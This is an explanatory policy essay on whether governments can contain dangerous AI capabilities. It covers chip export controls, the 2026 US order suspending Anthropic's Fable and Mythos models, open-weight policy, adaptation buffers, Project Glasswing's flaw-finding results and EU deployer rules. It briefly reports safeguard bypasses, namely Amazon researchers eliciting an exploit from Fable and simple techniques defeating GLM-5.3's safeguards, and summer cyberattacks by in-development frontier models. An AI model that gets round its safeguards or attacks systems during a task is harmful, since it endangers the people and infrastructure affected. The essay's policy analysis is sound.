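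Even a dozen possible publishers may not make a release almost certain, because they may not decide independently. Suppose five companies have a dangerous capability, and each has a 50% chance of publishing it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 0.5^5, or about 3%. But if all five are Chinese, and there is a 20% chance that Beijing bars such releases, the chance that none publishes rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. Adding five more Chinese companies would lower it only to about 20%, while adding one American company with the same 50% chance of publishing would halve it to about 11%.

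A Chinese ban would also have to last. As training gets cheaper, more companies in more countries can afford to reach the same fixed level of capability, and any of them could publish a model that has it. China and the United States together could probably delay a release, but to prevent one they would have to persuade or control a growing number of other governments and companies. The premise that somebody will eventually release any fixed level of capability is therefore strong, unless developers find a way to publish models that lack the dangerous ability.

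The public may not always be able to download a model close to the frontier. That requires a company that can afford to train such models and is willing to keep giving them away. Only a handful of companies currently meet both conditions, and most of them answer to the Chinese government. If Beijing stopped granting licences, everyone would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro, including its hacking abilities, but the gap between it and the best closed models would grow until somebody outside China published a better model.

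## Attempts to contain AI and how well they have held

To keep a dangerous capability from attackers, a government has to act before anyone publishes a model that has it, or control something else that attackers need. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) probably makes the strongest case that governments can still do this. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They want governments to treat AI much like the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

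### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI from terrorists, but their nonproliferation plan doesn't try to keep it from China. They expect superpowers to deter one another, because each could sabotage a rival's AI project if it looked too threatening. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can get. Hendrycks and colleagues think even bitter rivals could cooperate on this, and point out that the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

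The first of their three levers is the supply of chips. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips were still there. The chips could also help expose smuggling, because a chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. Manufacturers could program it to stop working in the wrong country. They could add this to existing designs by updating the firmware, the basic software built into the chip.

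A second way to contain AI is for companies to secure their model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who thinks all models should be free, from taking them. They don't want companies to try to keep out the best foreign intelligence agencies, because that could take years and would mean removing many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about weights being published than about a superpower stealing them, because terrorists can use a published model too.

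Safeguards are the third way to contain AI. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests that it is working on weapons. Virologists and others with a good reason could get fuller access after proving who they are. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, but they would not require developers to get a licence.

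Supporters of containment don't expect any single measure to stop every attacker. They compare chip controls, security against theft and model safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If, for illustration, each measure stopped 80% of attackers and the measures failed independently, only 0.2^3, or 0.8%, of attackers would get past all three. But publishing a model defeats two of the measures at once, since someone who downloads it has no need to steal it and can strip out its safeguards. That leaves only the chip controls, which 20% of attackers would get past.

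Even 20% may be optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its test results to show that chips matter. That is a good reason to think a terrorist group can't train a leading model, but the group may still be able to run one that somebody else trained. So the plan depends heavily on another of their proposals, an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist. That capability threshold is fixed, so the agreement would have to bind more companies every year as training got cheaper. The agreement would be easiest to start now, while only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier.

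### Chips for China

The US government has tried to contain AI mainly by controlling chips, but its main target has been China, the kind of rival that Hendrycks and colleagues would deter rather than contain. The record of these controls is therefore a better test of whether a government can hold back a rich country than of whether it can stop terrorists.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published what became known as the AI diffusion rule. According to Mince (2025), in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule required licences to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with various exceptions, and revised a programme for approving data centres abroad. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, but exempted published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS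 Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that a model counted as advanced if it took 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning.

The threshold has become too high, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it. Officials would have had to keep lowering it as training methods improved, bringing more developers under the rule each time, whereas in the 1990s they had to keep raising the speed limit for exported computers.

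The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it "stifled American innovation", and stopped enforcing it. Nobody tried worldwide licensing for long enough to find out whether it would work.

The administration then loosened the controls on China itself, deciding to let it buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though not the company's newest. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judge that in the short term these sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power, including for training frontier models. The US government takes a share of the proceeds. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, called this "not a smart way to make policy".

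Many chips also reached China without permission. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China has received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, enough for several of the world's largest clusters. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have requested records of an investigation in Singapore to see whether U.S. officials mishandled a chip diversion case.

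Chinese companies did not need to smuggle leading Nvidia chips to use them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a company that could not legally buy the chips could still rent time on them in another country. For a developer training a model, renting is nearly as good as owning.

The Commerce Department finally addressed remote access to advanced chips in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centres now need a licence to use these chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials think chips sold there may end up elsewhere. American companies operating in those five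 countries are largely exempt if the seller reports the deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Data centres have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off the customers concerned, so the rule has hardly had time to work. By December 5, SemiAnalysis had already counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled because of it. AIAIAI.FYI also reports the firm's view that Chinese developers may move their training to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. If they do, they will depend more on Chinese chips, smuggled chips and chips the US government approves for sale to them.

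The controls have probably slowed China down, since its developers are still short of computing power. But the controls haven't kept any known capability out of Chinese hands for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British government's simulated networks less than five months after Mythos 5 came out. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, though nobody can measure by how much.

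Chip controls have partly succeeded in keeping China behind the frontier, and most of their failures were in execution. Washington left the rental market open for years, didn't stop large-scale smuggling and approved the H200 sales. A more determined government could have done better on all three. But no amount of enforcement could keep a fixed capability from China permanently, because reaching it takes less computation each year.

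### Turning off Claude

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to a closed model. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

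Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government heard about the research and became alarmed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

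The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks says that a trusted partner had shown that users could get a working cyberweapon out of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

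Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It later tested eight other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, reports that by all accounts the abilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge.

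Some people suspected the order was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the former Trump adviser Dean Ball, who couldn't tell whether the new order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Ball was astonished that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britons from using an American model. Others had less sympathy for Anthropic, which had been warning publicly that its Mythos models were dangerous.

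The government soon began lifting its restrictions. On June 26 it let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. It lifted the rest on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick warnings about misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. So the episode gave the government more influence over how leading companies release their models.

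The order did very little to stop attackers, since anyone who wanted the exploit in Amazon's report could get it from at least eight other models. It kept the public from using Fable for about 19 days and temporarily took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to defend computer systems. According to a July 2026 article in Lawfare, the order also damaged trust abroad, because foreign rivals can now advertise that Washington cannot switch off their models.

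Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it is to maintain such a restriction when similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That seems right for the ability Amazon had demonstrated, a fixed level of capability that had already spread, but less clearly so for the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. Anthropic says no other model could match it in June, and the first open-weight model to do about as well in the British tests came out in November. An order that covered only Mythos-level hacking might have protected a valuable capability for nearly five months.

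The order showed how quickly a government can cut off a closed model. Its failures were mostly in execution. Officials targeted a capability that was already widely available, gave no notice, and demanded a nationality check that Anthropic had no way to carry out. A better-prepared government and company could avoid all of these problems, but the restriction would still lose its value once somebody else matched the model.

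### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order might not have survived in court, either. US export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law can treat this as an export to the foreigner's home country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can also notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence, without the usual public process.

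The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. One of the two provisions that Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for denying a model to people from other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer.

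The main dispute is over what a user receives. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't a "release" of technology, which a deemed export requires. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies across the industry have relied on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

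The government could answer that a rival with enough access to a model can distil it and gain much of what the weights would provide. Harvard Law Review compares this to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The analogy is good, but it works best if distillation is slow and difficult, and Anthropic's complaints about industrial-scale copying rather weaken it.

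Rozenshtein considers two narrower ways to apply the law. The government could control the weights, which clearly are technology. But because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, this would mainly affect its foreign researchers, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. The government could instead control particular answers that contain information needed to make something already under export control, such as certain hacking tools. That fits the danger better, but it would justify cutting off all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers.

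Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the order a week later, leaving open whether the Commerce Department can regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Congress could settle this with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would give the department that power. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department doesn't already have it. The November chip rule may have a firmer legal basis, because it regulates the physical chips in a data centre according to who will use them.

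Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. If Congress created such a process, the legal weakness of the June order would disappear. The order provides little evidence about whether controls on closed models can work once the law clearly allows them.

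### Weights that anyone can download

When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some officials suggested that the US government was about to restrict Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. According to Sharma, Washington considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List (a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply), imposing sanctions, and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host.

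Each of these measures would have affected different people. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, which might slow its next model. Sanctions could keep Americans from doing business with the company. Liability would encourage American cloud companies to drop its models, which would cut off customers who can't run such large models themselves. But people who had already downloaded a model would keep their copies, and a hosting company in another country could continue to offer it.

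The US government did not ban open-weight models. American technology companies had campaigned hard against restrictions, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea. But it argues that the campaign went too far by suggesting that open-weight models should also be exempt from rules on reducing risk. Their developers, like those of closed models, could be required to make their models reasonably safe before releasing them.

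For now, the White House has exempted American open-weight models from its framework for testing new models, but they could face tests later if their abilities improve sharply. It showed the framework to leading AI companies on August 4 and didn't intend to publish it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the framework asks only the developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them before release. Submission is voluntary, though some people in the industry think refusing would be risky.

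The government tests models that a company can still correct or switch off but exempts open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them. It may do so because the framework targets frontier models. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind the best closed models in early December, so attackers would gain little from it that they couldn't already get elsewhere. But this reasoning fails for dangers that don't depend on how far a model trails the frontier, such as help with making a pathogen. The framework would miss that danger anyway because it looks only at hacking.

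American officials also have to consider who would benefit from restrictions. An August article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and small companies will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Shutting down American open-weight developers probably wouldn't slow China, and those users would choose Chinese models. The White House's support for open models has been lukewarm, though. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a national security strategy published that month lists 12 subfields of AI and autonomy without mentioning open weights, although its lists are not meant to be complete.

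Requiring licences to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s, the printed source code of PGP was hard to ban because it was a book. Courts may see weights differently, because they are numbers that hardly anyone could read for meaning. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but advises the government to build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

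So far, US policy has not kept any published model from anyone. But the US government has not tried to stop its own companies from publishing dangerous models, so this is little evidence that a government can't. It could inspect Amazon's next model before release, much as it inspects Anthropic's. It would need the Chinese government's help to inspect Moonshot's. Once a model is published, no agency, however well run, could collect all the copies.

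In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many users need and few suppliers provide, so a government can reach the users by regulating the suppliers. Published weights are no longer a chokepoint because anyone can copy them, but the chips needed to run the model may be.

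How well the new chip licensing rules work depends on how many chips a user needs. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could just about hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.5 terabytes of weights, and a practical system would need a few more. The rules could seriously hinder a company that wants to serve Kimi to millions of people, because it would need thousands of chips. But a criminal who wants a private copy needs only a dozen or so, and can rent them by the hour from a data centre whose operator has no reason to notice him.

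## What can be done with the time a delay buys

A criminal who can rent a dozen chips can run almost any published model, so containment can at best delay his access to a dangerous one. Toner thinks a delay is worthwhile if people use it to prepare. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or release new pathogens, that some will try, and that a single success could kill millions. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must keep such models scarce indefinitely. But she also criticises opponents of controls who think it is enough to show that permanent scarcity won't work, because that does nothing about the attackers.

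Many people who call for nonproliferation hold a view close to this one. When Toner presses them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two in open releases, better protection against Chinese theft and time for defenders to adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want to keep dangerous models from terrorists permanently.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time available for preparation an adaptation buffer. It starts when people learn that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available:

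B = t_spread − t_warning

Let D be the time from the warning until defences are ready. If B is at least D, the defences are ready in time. Otherwise people are exposed for D − B.

Suppose a closed model unexpectedly shows a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models reach it in June, so B is five months. A software company that needs three months to fix its program and update its customers' computers finishes in April, with two months to spare. A water company that needs a year to replace old control equipment finishes the following January, after seven months of exposure.

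Toner recommends two ways to lengthen the buffer, and both would have helped the water company. If someone had forecast the ability the previous September, the company would have had four more months. A three-month delay in the open release would have provided the rest of the time it needed.

A month of earlier warning adds as much to B as a month of delay. A delay keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well, and it works only if every company that could publish such a model takes part. A forecast restricts nobody, but it may be wrong or people may ignore it. If the software company waits three months before starting work, it will be a month late as well.

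Toner's example of useful forecasting is the uplift trial, in which a developer tests how much its model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. She thought the results were already a clear warning that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun and people should start preparing.

The trend gave much less warning for hacking. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) in developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw. Anyone extending the trend would have expected such a model around November.

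The buffer ends as soon as attackers can use the capability, however they get access to it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April and criminals had got around its safeguards, B would have been close to zero, no matter how long open-weight developers took to catch up.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the possible preparations. They assume that a capability has spread and look for later points at which people can still prevent or reduce the harm. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid.

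Avoidance makes a group less likely to attempt an attack. Governments could agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders, or make it harder to get something besides AI that an attacker needs, as DNA synthesis screening does in biology. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. For example, a power grid's operator can use AI to find and patch flaws in its software. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, as backup power does for a hospital.

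Nobody can write a software patch before finding the specific flaw it fixes. But a hospital can buy a backup generator without waiting for a warning about AI, because a generator helps in any power cut, including one caused by a storm. Work on general measures like this can start early, so they are useful even when they take longer to put in place than the delay lasts.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay about the same framework, cites road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Cars got seatbelts and crumple zones, governments enforced speed limits, and people became less tolerant of drink-driving. This is good evidence that adaptation can work, but cars had been killing people for decades before deaths began to fall. Bernardi and colleagues add that it also took decades to act against smoking after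 its dangers were widely understood.

One proposal is for societies to use the time to get faster at a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H made an early start on defending against hacking. They expected AI to become good at finding security flaws, so they funded work to protect critical infrastructure.

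### When a stronger model protects against a weaker one

Defenders can also prepare by using the best closed models before attackers have anything as good. Suppose the newest closed model can find 80 of a program's 100 flaws, and the open-weight models available five months later will be able to find 50 of those 80. If the developer fixes all 80 before then, an attacker with an open-weight model will find nothing. If the developer fixes only 40, chosen at random, the attacker can still expect to find about 25, and may need only one.

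A stronger model for finding flaws is not much help to a developer who already lacks the time to fix them. It can also miss flaws that an attacker would find with a weaker model, especially if the attacker pays for a much longer search.

Defenders may not have needed Mythos Preview to find flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded in software from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

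Epoch AI concludes that the model was a big advance in exploiting flaws but perhaps a smaller one in finding them. Defenders can still use the exploits it builds to check whether a suspected flaw is real. But if older models were already good at finding flaws, companies could have started a large search before April and had more time to fix what they found.

In biology, a better model is less likely to be enough. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". A strong model might design a vaccine against a virus that a weaker model had helped someone make, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions. D would depend mostly on trials and manufacturing, so the most useful preparations are probably those that don't depend on knowing the pathogen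 in advance. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

Software can be hard to defend too. A large company can update its servers quickly, but *The dual use gap*, another forum post, points out that many weak targets are small teams, local governments and abandoned code. An attacker can try the same methods on all of them, while each defender has to make a fix work on its own system. Even if AI helps defence more than attack overall, these organisations may benefit little.

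### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to a real trial of Toner's idea. On April 7, 2026, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that could use it to protect important software. The eleven launch partners it named included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

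In about the first six weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose these examples, and outsiders can't see how many flaws most partners have fixed. Still, Mozilla's case is what Toner hoped for, since it fixed the flaws months before any open-weight model could search for them equally well.

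Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out the company's count of reports and fixes in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
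| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws never reached the people who could fix them. Anthropic pays six security firms to check what its models find, and by November they had checked 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them to be real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that a shortage of people to do this work is holding the company up. Anthropic has begun sending unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking.

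The maintainers were short of time too, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Between May and November they fixed about 23 reported flaws a week, while Anthropic sent about 149 new reports a week. At 23 fixes a week, they would need almost four years to get through the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no more arrived. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or too trivial to fix, and many were recent, so the true backlog is probably smaller.

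VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, with only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are the findings that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how many flaws were fixed, though it is still small next to 37,966.

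VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is more persuasive about the burden on maintainers. Curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. Cornelißen also mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put 51.3% in those categories. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

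VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the project had succeeded and the flaws were fixed before attackers got to them.

Money and staff seem to have affected the speed of repair more than model quality did. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. Yet Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In hindsight, more of the money should probably have gone to people who could check reports and write patches.

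### How long the head start lasted

In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities had arrived. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 to selected security partners in mid-August. It then published the weights. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. So the buffer lasted about five months, or a little longer on measures that put GLM-5.3 further behind.

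Five months is barely enough time for the software industry's usual process for fixing security flaws. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the developer fixes it, and for about 45 days after the fix comes out so that users can install it. A fix that takes the full 90 days therefore uses up 135 of the roughly 150 days. Any flaw found more than about two weeks into the five months could still be going through this process when they end.

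Fixing a flaw can also create a risk, because open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and attackers can read it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 used this gap to attack six recent versions of Firefox. D therefore has to include the time until users have installed the update. Mozilla could shorten that time by shipping fixes sooner after it publishes them.

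### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Serious flaws in other popular software, including the platform GitLab, became known at about the same time, and some people called the month "Black October".

Lambert (2026), who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's risks to cybersecurity have started to materialise. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were strained. He thinks this looks like a sign that the system is working, because more people were being brought in to patch the flaws.

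PHP's developers could treat two critical flaws as an emergency, but maintainers can't do that for each of the thousands of reports in Anthropic's backlog. Few of those flaws would get as much attention.

Lambert had long thought that worries about open models and hacking were exaggerated. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models a blessing, because it left time to watch the frontier while letting open models thrive. In early October he went further, arguing that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, "the world would have been more or less fine", because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible effect.

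After the October flaws and a rise in reported hacks, Lambert still largely stands by his view but says he is "nervous about it". He admits that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. He also gives more credit to the AI safety writers who predicted instability rather than disaster. But he distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure going down, and by the end of October he had seen only the first.

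His argument about April leaves out the head start that defenders had by the time GLM-5.3 came out. They had already had months to use Mythos Preview, and Mozilla and other partners had fixed many of the flaws in their software. Defenders wouldn't have had that time after a leak in April, so the quiet September is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary. It isn't strong evidence that the delay worked either, since most of the open-source flaws were still unfixed and attackers seem to have made little use of them.

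### Harm from open and closed models

People can search for flaws with either open-weight or closed models, and the Glasswing partners use a closed one. The October flaws are therefore not evidence that open-weight models caused the trouble. Banning open-weight models would probably not have stopped the rush of disclosures, though attackers may have used such models afterwards.

Closed models have also caused harm directly. *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026) refers to a run of cyberattacks in the summer by frontier models still in development. That summer, an incident involving OpenAI led to an accidental attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, Andrew Ng cites the attack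 as a clear example of how open models make defence easier. It is a good example, but only one, and other defenders may do better with a closed model.

An adaptation buffer can't help with an attack by an unreleased model. If outsiders first learn of the capability from the attack, B is zero. Protection has to come from the developer's own security or from general measures already in place.

The best evidence of danger from open-weight models comes from tests, such as the Firefox experiment. Nobody has publicly tied a major attack to GLM-5.3 the way people tied the summer incidents to closed models. But someone who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer, so such attacks would be hard to identify.

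### Whether there is enough time

Defenders may be getting less time to prepare for hacking by open models. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and its estimates of that lag fell between 2025 and mid-2026. Closed models were also improving faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length roughly doubles during a five-month lag, so by the time defenders finish preparing for one model, the lag for the next has already started.

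Toner warns that a buffer could also vanish if someone invents a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. There would then be no gap between learning of the danger and its spread.

Preparing is harder when several dangers arrive at once, because the same people often have to deal with all of them. Suppose a government team needs four months to prepare for each of two dangers, and the same five-month buffer covers both. The team could handle either danger alone, but it will finish preparing for the second three months late.

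Toner concedes that very fast progress could defeat her strategy. She writes, "I don't particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption, international turmoil and perhaps a loss of control over superintelligent AI. She still thinks that making the most of each buffer is a better bet than clamping down on access.

AI could also speed up the preparations, which would shorten D. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models, if trustworthy, could use a lead of about six months to warn people about dangerous open-weight models and plan a response. That condition is doubtful, since the same post says that nobody currently knows how to align AI (make it reliably pursue the goals people intend). Toner is much less hopeful about adaptation when the danger comes from the AI itself, because people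 have no experience managing machines more capable than they are.

A long buffer is wasted if nobody has the job of using it. Bernardi and colleagues worry that many organisations lack the money, skills or authority to respond, and that some problems need several countries to act together. They want governments and philanthropists to pay for adaptation directly. Climate policy has a similar division between preventing a problem and adapting to it, and has had much longer to develop it, but adaptation still gets only about 27% of the money, according to an OECD estimate they cite. Much of the work during AI's first big buffer fell to volunteers who had not asked for it.

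## Rules for those who deploy AI

Rules on deployers also create work for people who didn't build the model, though they at least chose to use it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains some of the most detailed rules of this kind. It regulates developers too, and its main duties for deployers haven't taken effect yet.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines a provider as one who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then releases it or puts the system to use under its own name. A deployer is one who uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider is usually the developer, but a company can become a provider without training a model from scratch.

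The Act also separates models from systems. A general-purpose model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can do thousands of tasks. A system is what somebody builds with a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many systems for hiring and lending, and safety components in products such as lifts.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on a European Commission website, sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do:

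- follow the provider's instructions
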